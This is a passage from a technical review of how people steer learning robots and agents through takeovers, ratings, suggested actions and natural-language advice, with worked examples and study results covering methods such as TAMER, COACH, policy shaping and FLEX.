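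In the comparison where RLIF learned neither simulated task, HIL-SERL also failed, but the new method learned both. At about ten steps a second, the step limits amounted to only 13 and 20 minutes of practice, far less than the hour or more that Luo and colleagues allowed. When a real two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the new method succeeded half the time after 17 takeovers, while a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning never succeeded, even after 36.

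Poor corrections do the most damage to methods that copy them. The humanoid robot in *ROVE* has 50 controllable dimensions, and its operators wear a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the robot's hands back just after taking over. The policy trained with HG-DAgger picked up this behavior and performed worse than the starting policy, which had learned only from demonstrations.

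*ROVE* instead trains a value function to estimate which segments of a recording moved the task forward. It labels roughly the best 30 per cent of segments as good and the rest as bad, and trains the policy to tell the two apart. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent for erasing a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent for putting bread in a toaster. The robot learned only between rounds, not during steering, so this method is slower than live correction in HIL-SERL.

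Mo and colleagues interpret a takeover as a comparison: the person preferred their own action to the robot's, although neither may have been ideal. Their method, OHP-RL, keeps the ordinary reward and adds a term that moves the policy's action closer to the person's and further from the overridden one. A weight between 0 and 1 controls the strength of this term in each state. Its target is:

σ( Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_policy) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

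If the human action has a value of 0.9 and the robot's current choice has a value of 0.1, the target is 0.69. If the robot improves until those values are reversed, the target falls to 0.31. So the guidance weakens once the robot's choice looks better than the person's. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes the weight towards zero.

The bell task shows why this can matter even with a working reward. The robot had to press the bell from above, but a policy trained without the comparisons tended to rush and slide sideways near the bell. The takeovers conveyed a preference for how to press it, which the reward for success did not include. Mo and colleagues reached 100 per cent success on this task, 70 per cent with the ball and 68 per cent with the sandbag. When they removed the reward and kept only the comparisons, success on the bell task fell to 34 per cent.

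They also tested corrections that only moved the arm away from danger, which contain little more information than a stop. Success with the sandbag fell from 68 to 52 per cent. A rival method that relied more on imitating the corrections dropped from 66 to 30 per cent.

### What a takeover demands of the person

A person who takes over has to produce the robot's actions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not apply to tasks people cannot demonstrate. For example, someone can see that a six-legged robot is walking badly but be unable to set the torque at every joint. The interface can make control easier, but it also limits what the person can show. Participants in *Q-OIL* could move, open and close the simulated gripper, but not rotate it.

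The person must also keep up with the robot. Luo and colleagues considered takeovers impractical for the Jenga task because the whip moves at high speed, so they trained the robot from 30 demonstrations and its own practice. *ROVE* paused the humanoid before each takeover so that the operator could match its pose, then filtered the first commands to prevent sudden movements. This requires a robot that can safely stop mid-task, such as one standing at a whiteboard, so it would not work for a car approaching a bend.

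The human's skill matters because these algorithms assume that human actions are good. Proxy value propagation gives every human action a value of 1, and Peng and colleagues found that poor demonstrations harmed learning. In simulations for *Q-OIL*, imitation methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive when the corrections were perfect but fell behind as the corrections got worse.

Peng and colleagues also assume that the person is available and attentive throughout training, but the agent's exploration makes it harder to stay attentive. Their participants became tired when the car chose its actions partly at random, because they had to watch for sudden jerks, so the researchers removed the randomness from the policy. In one driving simulator, the policy succeeded 73 per cent of the time without the randomness and only 20 per cent with it. The need for human supervision therefore limits how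 freely an agent can explore, although the person's own actions provide some of the missing variety.

### Whether automation keeps the person's intent

A program that takes over in the person's place removes much of this work. Deng and colleagues report that, compared with HIL-SERL, UniIntervene reduced human interventions by 57 per cent and raised the success rate by 8.6 per cent, or seven percentage points. With only 20 trials on each of five tasks, the difference in success could be due to chance, but the reduction in human interventions is large.

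UniIntervene estimates the robot's progress to decide when to step in. It learns to do this from labels that rise steadily from 0 at the start of a successful run to 1 at the end, and stay at 0 throughout a failed one. During practice, the program adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate and multiplies the total by the progress still to be made. A stall at an estimated progress of 0.3 therefore counts seven times as much as the same stall at 0.9. If the result is high enough, the program searches past interventions for a similar situation and steers the robot towards a promising state reached later in that run.

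This memory preserves some of the person's intent, because it contains situations in which people stepped in and good states that followed. The program also intervenes at similar moments to the people in *Q-OIL*, who tended to step in when progress stalled. But it can only act on what its progress estimate measures. If a robot slides sideways into the bell, that estimate may show excellent progress, and the program would not intervene. Mo and colleagues' operators did intervene, because they cared how the robot reached the bell.

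The successor, UniIntervene++, chooses between three controllers: the learning policy, a program that guides the arm back to a demonstrated path, and CodePolicy, a program that assembles movements into a plan for the task. It learns which to use from the task reward, minus a penalty for using help. In a ring-transfer task, the learning policy's share of control grew from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent.

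Lin and colleagues report that people controlled less than 1 per cent of steps, but that the robot received human or automated help on 56 per cent. Code input replaced most of the steering that a person would otherwise have done by hand. When the researchers removed CodePolicy, the trained robot failed every trial on both tasks they tested, because it had almost no successes to learn from.

A person can still take over, and the steps they control go into the demonstration buffer. But suppose that halfway through training, the person decides the robot should fold a towel in thirds instead of in half. CodePolicy would keep folding it in half, and the robot would still get a reward for that. The person could demonstrate the new fold, but the robot would get no reward for it until someone changed the test for success.

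## Ratings and suggested actions from a person watching

Many people who could not control a robot themselves could still tell it to turn right at a junction, or judge the turn it has just made. Rating takes the least skill. Knox and Stone point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) that someone who cannot pilot a simulated helicopter can still judge how well it is flying.

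Ratings also carry less information than suggested actions. If a robot has four possible moves, "turn right" identifies one of them, while "bad" rules out only the move it just tried. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) expresses the difference in bits, with two for a suggestion among four actions and one for a good-or-bad rating. How much of this information the agent retains depends on where the designer feeds the rating or suggestion into the learning algorithm.

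### Four places to connect the signal

The table gives a formula for each of the four places that Najar and Chetouani distinguish. In the formulas, h is the person's numerical rating, Ĥ is a learned model that predicts it, and β is a weight that the designer usually reduces over time. The policy π_R comes from the reward, and π_H comes from the person.

| What the input changes | Formula | What remains when the person stops |
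|---|---|---|
| The reward | r′ = r + β × h | Altered Q-values, until unrated experience replaces them |
| The values | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a) | The model's contribution, while β is above zero |
| The policy | π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) × π_H(s, a) | The human policy, while the software stores it |
| The choice of the moment | a = a_human | Only what the agent learned from the result |

At the junction, the robot again starts with estimates of 5 for forward, 4 for left, 1 for right and 0 for waiting, and a learning rate of 0.5. The person suggests turning right. If the suggestion only replaces the robot's choice, and the turn earns 8 and completes the trip, the update is:

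Q(right) ← 1 + 0.5 × (8 − 1) = 4.5

On its next visit the robot goes forward again, because that action still has the highest estimate, 5. A second suggestion would make it turn instead, but if the turn earned only 4, no number of suggestions could raise its estimate above 4.

Adding a rating to the reward can raise the robot's estimate further, but only temporarily. If the person adds 2 points to each right turn that earns 4, the estimate approaches 6 and the robot comes to prefer turning right. When the person stops rating, the estimate drifts back towards 4 and the robot goes forward again.

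Ratings added to the reward can also make an agent loop. Suppose the person praises the robot with 1 point whenever it heads for the right-hand corridor, and stays silent when it backs out. With γ = 0.9, collecting a point on every second step forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. That is more than the 5 the robot expects from going forward, so it may go back and forth and never finish the trip. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, saw this with simulated teachers. Their Pac-Man agent moved between two neighbouring squares until a ghost came near.

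The designer can avoid such loops by treating each rating as a judgment of the action's value and not adding later ratings to it. If the model predicts a rating of 1 for turning right and 0 for everything else, β must exceed 4 before turning right scores higher than moving forward. In a variant called action biasing, the software adds this bonus only when the agent chooses an action and doesn't change the stored Q-values. Najar and Chetouani classify this as a change to the policy, but its direct effect ends when the bonus decays. After that, the robot keeps turning right only if the trips it made in the meantime earned enough reward.

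Knox and Stone later compared eight combination methods and found that methods did better the more directly they affected action selection, and worse the more they altered the Q-value updates. Najar and Chetouani, who review the comparison, attribute this to discounting, which makes a Q-value also reflect how far away the goal is, whereas a rating concerns only the action at hand.

### Multiplying two policies

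Policy shaping, the approach of Griffith and colleagues, keeps the person's judgement out of the rewards and Q-values altogether. It turns a person's "right" and "wrong" labels into a second policy and multiplies the two:

π_H(s, a) ∝ ( C / (1 − C) )^Δ(s, a)

Here Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for that action in that state. C is the designer's estimate of how often the person's labels are correct. The formula assumes that each state has only one best action.

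Najar and Chetouani note that methods built for ratings can also take suggestions, so the software can count "turn right" as one "right" (correct) label for that action. With C = 0.875, the human policy gives turning right a probability of 0.7 and each other action 0.1. If the robot's own policy is a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value, turning right starts at about 1.3 per cent. Multiplying by the human policy raises it only to 8.5 per cent. A second suggestion raises it to 39 per cent and a third to 82 per cent.

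A person can rate an action only after the robot has taken it. After one "wrong" label for going forward, the probability of going forward falls from 72 to 27 per cent, while turning left rises to 69 per cent and turning right reaches only 3.4 per cent. The label has the same effect as a stop would have had, and the person must now reject the left turn as well.

The labels do not decay, so they keep affecting the agent's choices even though the Q-values do not include them. The reward can still outweigh them. If good trips raise the Q-value for going forward by 2, the odds of going forward rise by a factor of 7.4, slightly more than the factor of 7 from a single label.

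### Ratings as the only guide

Knox and Stone's TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", does without a task reward. The agent learns to predict the person's ratings and takes the action with the highest prediction. In a small table of states and actions, the update would be:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α × ( h − Ĥ(s, a) )

The update has no term for the next state, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive person has already considered the consequences of the action. If all predictions at the junction start at zero, a rating of −1 for going forward lowers that prediction to −0.5, so the robot tries something else. After the person rates a right turn +1, its prediction is 0.5 and the robot keeps turning right, whatever reward the trip brings.

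The agent needs no random exploration as long as the person rejects unwanted actions, because each rejection makes it try the next candidate. It ignores silence, since the person may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied. The learned behaviour therefore persists after the ratings end, and the person can change it later by rating differently.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play *Tetris*, using one key for praise and another for disapproval. By the third game, the agents cleared 66 lines on average. Of the other programs that updated after every game, the best cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after about 120 games. Programs that searched directly for good policies needed thousands of games but played far better in the end, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines.

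Another nineteen people trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley, a standard task called Mountain Car. Four of them had no computer science background, and their agents did as well as the others' or slightly better. This is fairly direct evidence that people can shape a policy during learning without writing code, though both tasks were simple and Knox and Stone had already chosen the features the agent learned from.

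TAMER cannot use a task reward even when a good one exists. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) removes that restriction by combining the learned ratings with rewards from the environment.

### Ratings that depend on the agent's current policy

TAMER predicts a fixed rating for each action in each state. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that people's ratings of the same action change with the agent's policy. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, one group saw the dog cut through the forbidden squares, another saw it take a permitted detour, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

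Participants rated the dog's first step in that round on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 from people who had seen the bad route, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route. People approved of the step when it improved on the route they had seen before and disapproved when it showed no progress.

The advantage function describes ratings of this kind:

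A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is its value minus V(s), the value of following the current policy from that state. Suppose a person watching a robot at a junction values turning right at 10, turning left at 5 and going forward at 0. While the robot always goes forward, a left turn has an advantage of +5. Once the robot has learned to turn right, a left turn has an advantage of −5 and a right turn has an advantage of zero. People who rate actions by their advantage will therefore praise less as the agent improves.

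MacGlashan and colleagues built these ratings into COACH, an actor-critic method that replaces the critic with the person. It updates the policy's parameters θ by:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ ln π(s, a)

The rating f sets the sign and size of the change, and the gradient ∇ ln π points in the direction that makes the action more probable. If the robot at the junction has softmax preferences of 5, 4, 1 and 0 and a learning rate of 1, a single rating of +1 for turning right raises that action's probability from 1.3 to about 6 per cent. The rating changes the policy itself, so the effect lasts until later ratings reverse it.

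*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the ratings equal the advantage. People can only approximate the advantage, because they have to infer the agent's policy from watching it.

One of MacGlashan's co-authors used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of the five but tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test of TAMER, the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still and later a single reward for the same behaviour, after which the robot started to move. If TAMER predicts a rating of 5 for staying still and 3.5 for moving, a rating of 1 lowers the first prediction to 3 at a learning rate of 0.5, so mild praise works as a punishment. Under COACH, any positive rating strengthens the action. The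 only trainer was an expert who had helped to design COACH, so the comparison shows how TAMER can fail, but not how often it would with ordinary users.

### Matching a late rating to an action

People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to rate. By then a fast agent has made several more decisions, so praise for a right turn may reinforce a later action instead.

TAMER divides each rating among the agent's recent actions. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the person's delay in responding, and each action's share of the rating is the probability that falls within its time step. In Mountain Car, the steps lasted about 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a rating arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get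 37.5 per cent each.

COACH instead assumes a fixed delay between an action and its rating, and applies each rating less strongly to earlier actions. On the wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the delay was six steps, or 0.2 seconds. Ratings of +1 and −1 lost 5 per cent of their influence with each further step back, so their influence halved in a little under half a second. A rating of +4 lost only 0.01 per cent per step and could reinforce several minutes of behaviour. After using a ball to lure the robot to a cylinder, the trainer gave this rating to reward the whole sequence.

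The right delay depends on the task and the trainer, so a designer has to tune it before a non-programmer can use the button. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, reports success with a delay of just over a second.

Late suggestions often do less harm than late ratings. In Mountain Car, the best action is usually the same in neighbouring states, so "accelerate left" is probably still correct one step later. A late rating is more likely to be wrong because an untrained agent keeps changing its action. At a junction, however, a late "turn right" might send a robot into a wall.

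### How people use ratings and suggestions

People also use ratings to guide an agent's future actions, even when the algorithm treats them only as judgments of past ones. Najar and Chetouani describe experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people who could give only ratings used them for both purposes. Someone might praise the robot as it faces the right-hand corridor, to encourage it to enter, but the algorithm applies the praise to whatever the robot did just before. The agents learned significantly better when people had a separate way to give guidance.

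Bignold and colleagues compared ratings with suggested actions. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning each supervised one Mountain Car agent. Ten students rated their agent's last action and ten suggested its next one, with half a second to respond at each step. The suggestions were about twice as accurate as the ratings, and students gave them on more than twice as many steps. Sixty-six per cent of the ratings were positive.

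The difference in accuracy was large and statistically clear. The difference in how often people intervened when they had the chance was much less certain (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues counted it as significant by setting an unusual threshold of 0.1146, which equals the highest p-value among the results they accepted. They had also told every participant how to solve the task, and the simple rule for solving it was easy to turn into suggestions.

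The study did not measure which agents learned better. Bignold and colleagues cite simulations by Griffith and colleagues as evidence that agents learn faster from suggestions, but every method in those simulations used right-or-wrong labels. The simulations support a different way of using ratings and did not test suggestions.

Some people give no feedback at all. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), four of the 48 people who completed a virtual-reality task never pressed either of its two feedback buttons. Algorithms must also cope with gaps in feedback from people who do give some. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) found that people rating recorded *Pac-Man* games gave no feedback about 30 per cent of the time.

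### Real-time ratings alongside a reward

The largest of these live experiments, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), gave people a continuous scale instead of buttons. Fifty people without training in the tasks or algorithms watched an agent and moved a mouse pointer over a window to show how well it was doing. The software shifted the ratings back by one or two seconds, depending on the task, and added them to the reward at each step.

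A neural network meanwhile learned to predict the ratings. After ten minutes the person left, and the network supplied ratings for another ten. This addresses the fading that occurs when a person stops adding to the reward, but the network's ratings would still reflect the old standards if the person later wanted something else.

Human guidance made little difference in a simple bowling game. In two harder tasks, finding treasure in a maze and chasing an opponent, GUIDE achieved success rates up to 30 per cent higher than the same algorithm without human input, and reached that algorithm's level in half the time. The average GUIDE agent also beat an improved version of TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. Part of the benefit seems to come from exploration, because the guided agents were already searching the maze more efficiently after two minutes of ratings.

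The results varied between trainers. The 15 people who scored highest on tests of skills such as mental rotation and reaction time trained better agents, which came closer to the performance of agents that learned from a detailed reward written by experts. Zhang, Ji and colleagues treat that reward as an upper limit for their method. In both hard tasks, the person wanted the same outcome the agent was rewarded for, so the experiment shows that ratings can speed up learning but doesn't show that they can redirect an agent rewarded for something else.

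Some recent human studies avoid the timing problem by using recordings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated clips of simulated robots, and an algorithm learned a reward function from the ratings. The clips were 200 steps long because 50 steps were too few to judge the behaviour. This suggests many live ratings of single actions may be based on too little evidence.

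*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) asked ten people with reinforcement learning experience to compare recorded behaviours. They expressed 87 per cent more preferences in the same time when the interface showed groups of behaviours rather than pairs. The group interface produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions, which could easily be chance. Recordings suit someone who wants to shape a policy over many runs, but they don't help someone who wants the robot to turn immediately.

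### When the person is wrong

An input that isn't itself stored also does little lasting damage when it is wrong. If the person mistakenly tells the robot to wait at the junction, and waiting earns nothing and ends the trip, the robot's estimate for waiting stays at 0 and the mistake ruins only that trip. Bignold and colleagues warn that errors matter much more when software stores advice and applies it to similar states. Stored advice can be made to lose influence over time, but this weakens good advice too.

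Policy shaping lets a person cancel a mistaken label. If C is 0.875, mistakenly labelling going forward "right" multiplies its odds by 7, and one later "wrong" label restores them exactly. Setting C too high makes mistakes more dangerous. At 0.99, one "right" label multiplies the odds by 99, even if it is mistaken, and one suggestion would raise the probability of turning right from 1.3 to 57 per cent. At 0.5, the person's feedback has no effect.

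Griffith and colleagues tested this with simulated teachers on small versions of *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*. The table shows how much labels improved the total reward over 300 games, compared with learning without them.

| Use of the labels | Pac-Man, every action labelled correctly | Frogger, every action labelled correctly | Pac-Man, half labelled, 80% correct | Frogger, half labelled, 80% correct |
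|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Bonus at selection | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Added to the reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Policy shaping was clearly best with perfect labels, but with imperfect labels its lead shrank in *Frogger* and it fell behind in *Pac-Man*. The size of the bonus used in action selection was harder to set safely. In *Pac-Man*, a large bonus helped when 80 per cent of labels were correct, but made the agent much worse than an unaided one when the labels were barely better than chance.

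The simulated teachers made independent errors, which tend to cancel out, but Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges an action once may misjudge it every time. With C = 0.875, three identical mistakes would multiply the odds of the wrong action by 343.

When Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers, people did better than a simulated teacher. On one *Pac-Man* board, agents averaged 426 points over 1,000 games without labels, 444 with labels from the simulated teacher and 462 with labels from the volunteers. On a second board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and marked down moves from any other, while people accepted several. The volunteers rated recordings that paused after every move, so they did not have to deal with delays or changing behaviour, as they would with a live learner.

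Cederborg and colleagues told half the volunteers that the agent would take silence as approval. The averages for this group fell to 447 and 371, which removed most of the advantage over the simulated teacher. The researchers told the other half that silence meant the agent could have done better, and the averages for that group barely changed, at 459 and 410.

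## Turning words into something the agent can learn from

Someone who can only press one button for praise and another for disapproval cannot explain what they object to. If a delivery robot drives along the rim of a loading dock, a person would naturally say "keep away from the edge". This instruction applies to every trip, not just the last move. But the agent cannot use it until someone translates it into an action, a reward or part of the state, which for decades only a programmer could do.

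### Why advice had to be code

McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program that people could improve just by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how it worked. He argued that a program can learn something only if it is capable of being told it. But the statements had to be in a formal language, most likely a part of the predicate calculus, so users would have needed to know how to write logic.

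McCarthy also noticed that people mostly instruct machines with a sequence of commands, but instruct each other mostly by describing the situation and adding a few commands to say what they want. The listener can combine a description with what they already know, so the speaker needs to know less about the listener. A human driver can act on "There is a drop on the left", but Q-learning can't, because it has no way to infer that a drop makes some actions worse.

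Around 1980, Hayes-Roth and colleagues divided advice-taking into five steps, which Najar and Chetouani summarise:

1. The system asks for advice or receives it.
2. It converts the advice into an internal representation.
3. It converts that representation into something it can act on.
4. It adds the result to what it already knows.
5. It judges whether the advice was any good.

RAND's *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement*, a report on this work, treats bad results as a reason to learn more and explains how to find and fix the faults that caused them. But in the card-playing program that first used the scheme, the adviser wrote LISP code, so a human had already done most of the second step.

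In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer advise a Q-learning agent at any time during training by writing rules in a simple programming language. *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), a lecture on an earlier paper by the same researchers, reproduces a rule for a video game: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east and then north. The software turned each rule into extra units in the neural network that computed the Q-values. Training on later rewards adjusted these units along with the rest of the network, so it could correct bad advice.

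The agents in that paper trained for 1,000 episodes, received one piece of advice and trained for 2,000 more. Their average total reward was between 1.72 and 2.01, depending on the advice, compared with 1.32 for agents that trained for 3,000 episodes without any. The advice also changed how they played. Agents that were told how to eliminate enemies caught 0.44 of them on average instead of 0.15, and agents that were told what to do when surrounded survived for 46 actions instead of 33.

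In the 1990s, an observer who could write the rules could therefore steer an agent while it learned. Somebody also had to program the meaning of game-specific terms such as "near" and "surrounded".

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, tried to let the observer give advice in English. Their agents played a simulated football exercise in which three players keep the ball from two opponents. A parser translated sentences into CLANG, a formal language for coaching simulated teams. It turned "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10" into a rule by translating the first half into a condition and the second into an action. The team trained the parser on sentences from a collection of 500 CLANG statements with English translations. It translated about a third of new sentences entirely correctly and most of the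 others mostly correctly. Even a single error in a rule, however, may send the ball to the wrong player.

The learning experiments started from rules in the formal notation. Whenever a rule's condition held, the software added 2 to the value of the recommended action, or subtracted 2 from the value of an action the rule advised against. Three of the four rules helped, including one to hold the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres. The fourth was not to pass when the passer and the teammate were in the same 5-metre strip along the side of the field, because such passes often went out. It did not help consistently over five training runs.

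That fourth rule is close to "keep away from the edge", but the English doesn't specify the width of the strip, the action to discourage or the situations in which to discourage it, so the researchers had to choose them. Najar and Chetouani conclude that programming the meaning of advice for each new task takes expert skills that many users lack, and prevents teachers from using their own signals. Anyone can give advice and software can add it to the learner, but the step in between, grounding the words, shut out untrained users.

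### One sentence, three translations

Suppose the robot on the loading dock can reach a van by two routes. The one along the edge is shorter and worth 5, and the one through the middle is worth 4. A worker says "keep away from the edge".

A designer could translate this into an action preference by subtracting 2 from the value of the edge route, as Kuhlmann and colleagues' rules did. The total for that route drops to 3, so the robot goes through the middle. But the learning algorithm still corrects the total towards the rewards it observes. With a learning rate of 0.5, one exploratory trip along the edge raises the total from 3 to 4, and a second raises it to 4.5. The robot has then unlearned the advice and goes back to the edge. The preference may also name the wrong action. If the designer translates the sentence as "don't turn left", the preference is correct on the way out but wrong on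 the way back, when the drop is on the robot's right.

The second translation is a reward term, such as a penalty for every step within a metre of the drop. The algorithm cannot unlearn this, because the penalty is part of what it maximises. But the worker didn't give a number. If the edge route has ten steps near the drop, a penalty of 0.05 per step takes only 0.5 off that route's reward, leaving 4.5, and the robot still takes it. If the penalty is 1 and a van later parks where every route has six steps near the drop, the trip earns 5 but loses 6, so the robot stops delivering. Ignoring discounting, any penalty between 0.1 and about 0.8 would work in both cases, but a different dock would have a different range.

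The third option is to add a feature, a measurable property of the situation, such as the number of steps near the drop. This shows the robot what matters, but not how much or whether more of it is better or worse. The feature has no effect if its weight is zero, so the weight has to come from another source, such as demonstrations. The feature can also be too narrow. For example, measuring distance from the rim of this dock doesn't teach a robot anything about stairs.

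### Earlier ways to avoid the programmer

One solution is for the agent to learn what a signal means while it learns the task. In one method that Najar and Chetouani describe, whenever an action's Q-value changes, the software changes the link between the signal and that action by the same amount. Suppose a worker shouts "hup" as the robot turns right at a junction, and the successful trip raises the value of turning right by 2.5. The link between "hup" and turning right also grows by 2.5, so the shout makes the robot more likely to turn right at junctions it has never seen. But if the robot learns from the task reward, the reward also determines what the signal means. If left turns bring more reward, the robot will learn that "hup" means left, even if the worker meant right.

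In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening (2018) made grounding easy by limiting the vocabulary to four spoken words, "up", "down", "left" and "right", each tied to one action. The method is named after Newton's first law because a word acts like a push. After hearing "right", the agent keeps moving right for a set number of steps, then returns to ordinary learning. The software also stores the word for every state in which the agent followed it. When the agent returns to one of those states, it follows the stored word again, and only a new instruction can overwrite it.

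This keeps the agent from following a suggestion and then forgetting it. In simulations, an agent had to rescue an injured person and avoid radiation. Given the two instructions "down" and "right", it took the shortest path and scored 102 in every episode. Given four instructions that kept it away from the radiation, it scored 100 in every episode, and it kept to that path even though the reward function favoured the shorter one. Krening accepts this loss, arguing that people want an agent to do the task their way and become frustrated if it later drops their instructions.

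Stored instructions can also do harm. When a simulated teacher spoke on a fifth of the steps, agents that followed each instruction for five steps ended up with a worse policy than agents that followed it for one. The five-step agents had stored some instructions for squares next to a wall and kept driving into it. Krening expects a person would notice and correct this quickly.

Twenty-four people who were not experts in machine learning then trained this agent and one that used policy shaping. They found Krening's agent less frustrating and more intelligent, and it needed less training time and earned more reward. The comparison does not isolate the algorithm, because people gave the policy-shaping agent spoken praise and criticism instead of directions, and the software that sorted these remarks into positive and negative had been trained on film reviews.

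In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) separated learning to follow advice from learning a task. In the grounding phase, the agent practises on simple tasks with the advice included in its observations, and earns reward for following it. This produces a policy q(a | s, τ, c), where τ is the task and c is the advice. A coach then uses advice to guide this policy through a new task. The software records the successful runs and trains a second policy, π(a | s, τ), to choose the same actions without seeing the advice.

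The same method can teach the agent to follow more abstract advice. The agent first learns simple directions by reinforcement learning. A coach then uses them to guide it through a task while the software records an abstract instruction, such as "Open the blue door", alongside each step. A new policy learns to act on the abstract instruction alone. On the dock, a coach could use simple directions to steer the robot away from the drop until it had enough examples to connect that behaviour with "keep away from the edge".

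In a simulated maze, the method needed an eighth as many pieces of supervision as learning from demonstrations, and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. These totals include the grounding phase, and after four new mazes the method had saved as much supervision as that phase used. But the totals count one piece of advice, one demonstrated action and one reward as equal effort, which Watkins and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In two mazes with a four-legged robot, ordinary reinforcement learning eventually did better, because the method's progress levelled off.

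Most of the coaches were programs. In the human trials, researchers at Berkeley clicked on points for the agent to move towards, and each condition had only two or three runs. The results broadly matched the simulations, but they are little evidence of how untrained people would do with spoken instructions.

Other researchers trained networks on free text. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, used 1,935 examples of online workers explaining moves in the game *Frogger*. One network learned to produce similar advice for any screen, and another turned the advice into a score for each action. The agent mixed these scores with those of its own policy:

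scores = α × advice scores + (1 − α) × policy scores

The weight α shrank every 2,000 episodes, and for the last 4,500 of 10,500 episodes the agent relied on reward alone. The advised agent found a decent policy quickly, while an unadvised one struggled for about 3,000 episodes. When the only rewards were for reaching the goal and for dying, the unadvised agent learned to stand still. The workers wrote their explanations before training began, so a person watching the agent could not add one of their own.

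### Language models as translators

Large language models can now do much of this translation for ordinary sentences. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit the features a robot tracks. It assumes that the reward for a whole path, R, is a weighted sum of features:

R(path) = θ₁ × Φ₁(path) + θ₂ × Φ₂(path) + …

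Each Φ is a feature, and each θ is its weight. When a person types a correction, the language model makes up to three kinds of edit, in a fixed order. Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee and the person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The model first checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If not, it adds one for distance to the laptop and writes the code that computes it, so the person doesn't have to. It then infers the purpose of the correction and generalises the feature to all electronics. Finally, it masks features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

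FLEX learns the weights from demonstrations. It assumes that people usually demonstrate good paths but make mistakes, so the probability of a path is proportional to e raised to its reward. On the dock, if steps near the drop have a weight of zero, the edge route has a reward of 5 and the middle route 4, and a demonstrator would take the middle route 27 per cent of the time. If those steps have a weight of −0.3 and the edge route includes ten of them, its reward falls to 2, and the demonstrator would take the middle route 88 per cent of the time. One demonstration of the middle route is therefore more than three times as likely under the second weight, which is evidence that the person dislikes the edge.

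The researchers compared FLEX with three other methods. One only adds features, one starts with a long list of features and only masks them, and one asks the language model for a new feature list in a single step. The table gives scores from simple navigation tasks, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst.

| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs a feature removed | Needs all three |
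|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Masking only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One-step rewrite | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Of the three single edits, every method except the one-step rewrite scored lowest on broadening a feature, which fits the problem of the dock and the stairs. All four methods used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, so a newer model might narrow the gap between the one-step rewrite and FLEX.

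Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated robot arm, five in a row for each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the other two methods for understanding what they meant. In a separate test, the researchers combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX had learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. But the researchers had told participants which preference to teach and shown them the ideal path, so the study tested whether people could describe a known error, not whether they could work out what they wanted.

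FLEX uses the person's words only to choose a feature. If the person says "stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores "even further", because it learns all weights from the demonstrations. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences and fails for unusual ones. A worker who wanted the robot to stay close to the edge so that the middle was free for forklifts might have trouble conveying that.

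### Storing corrections as skills

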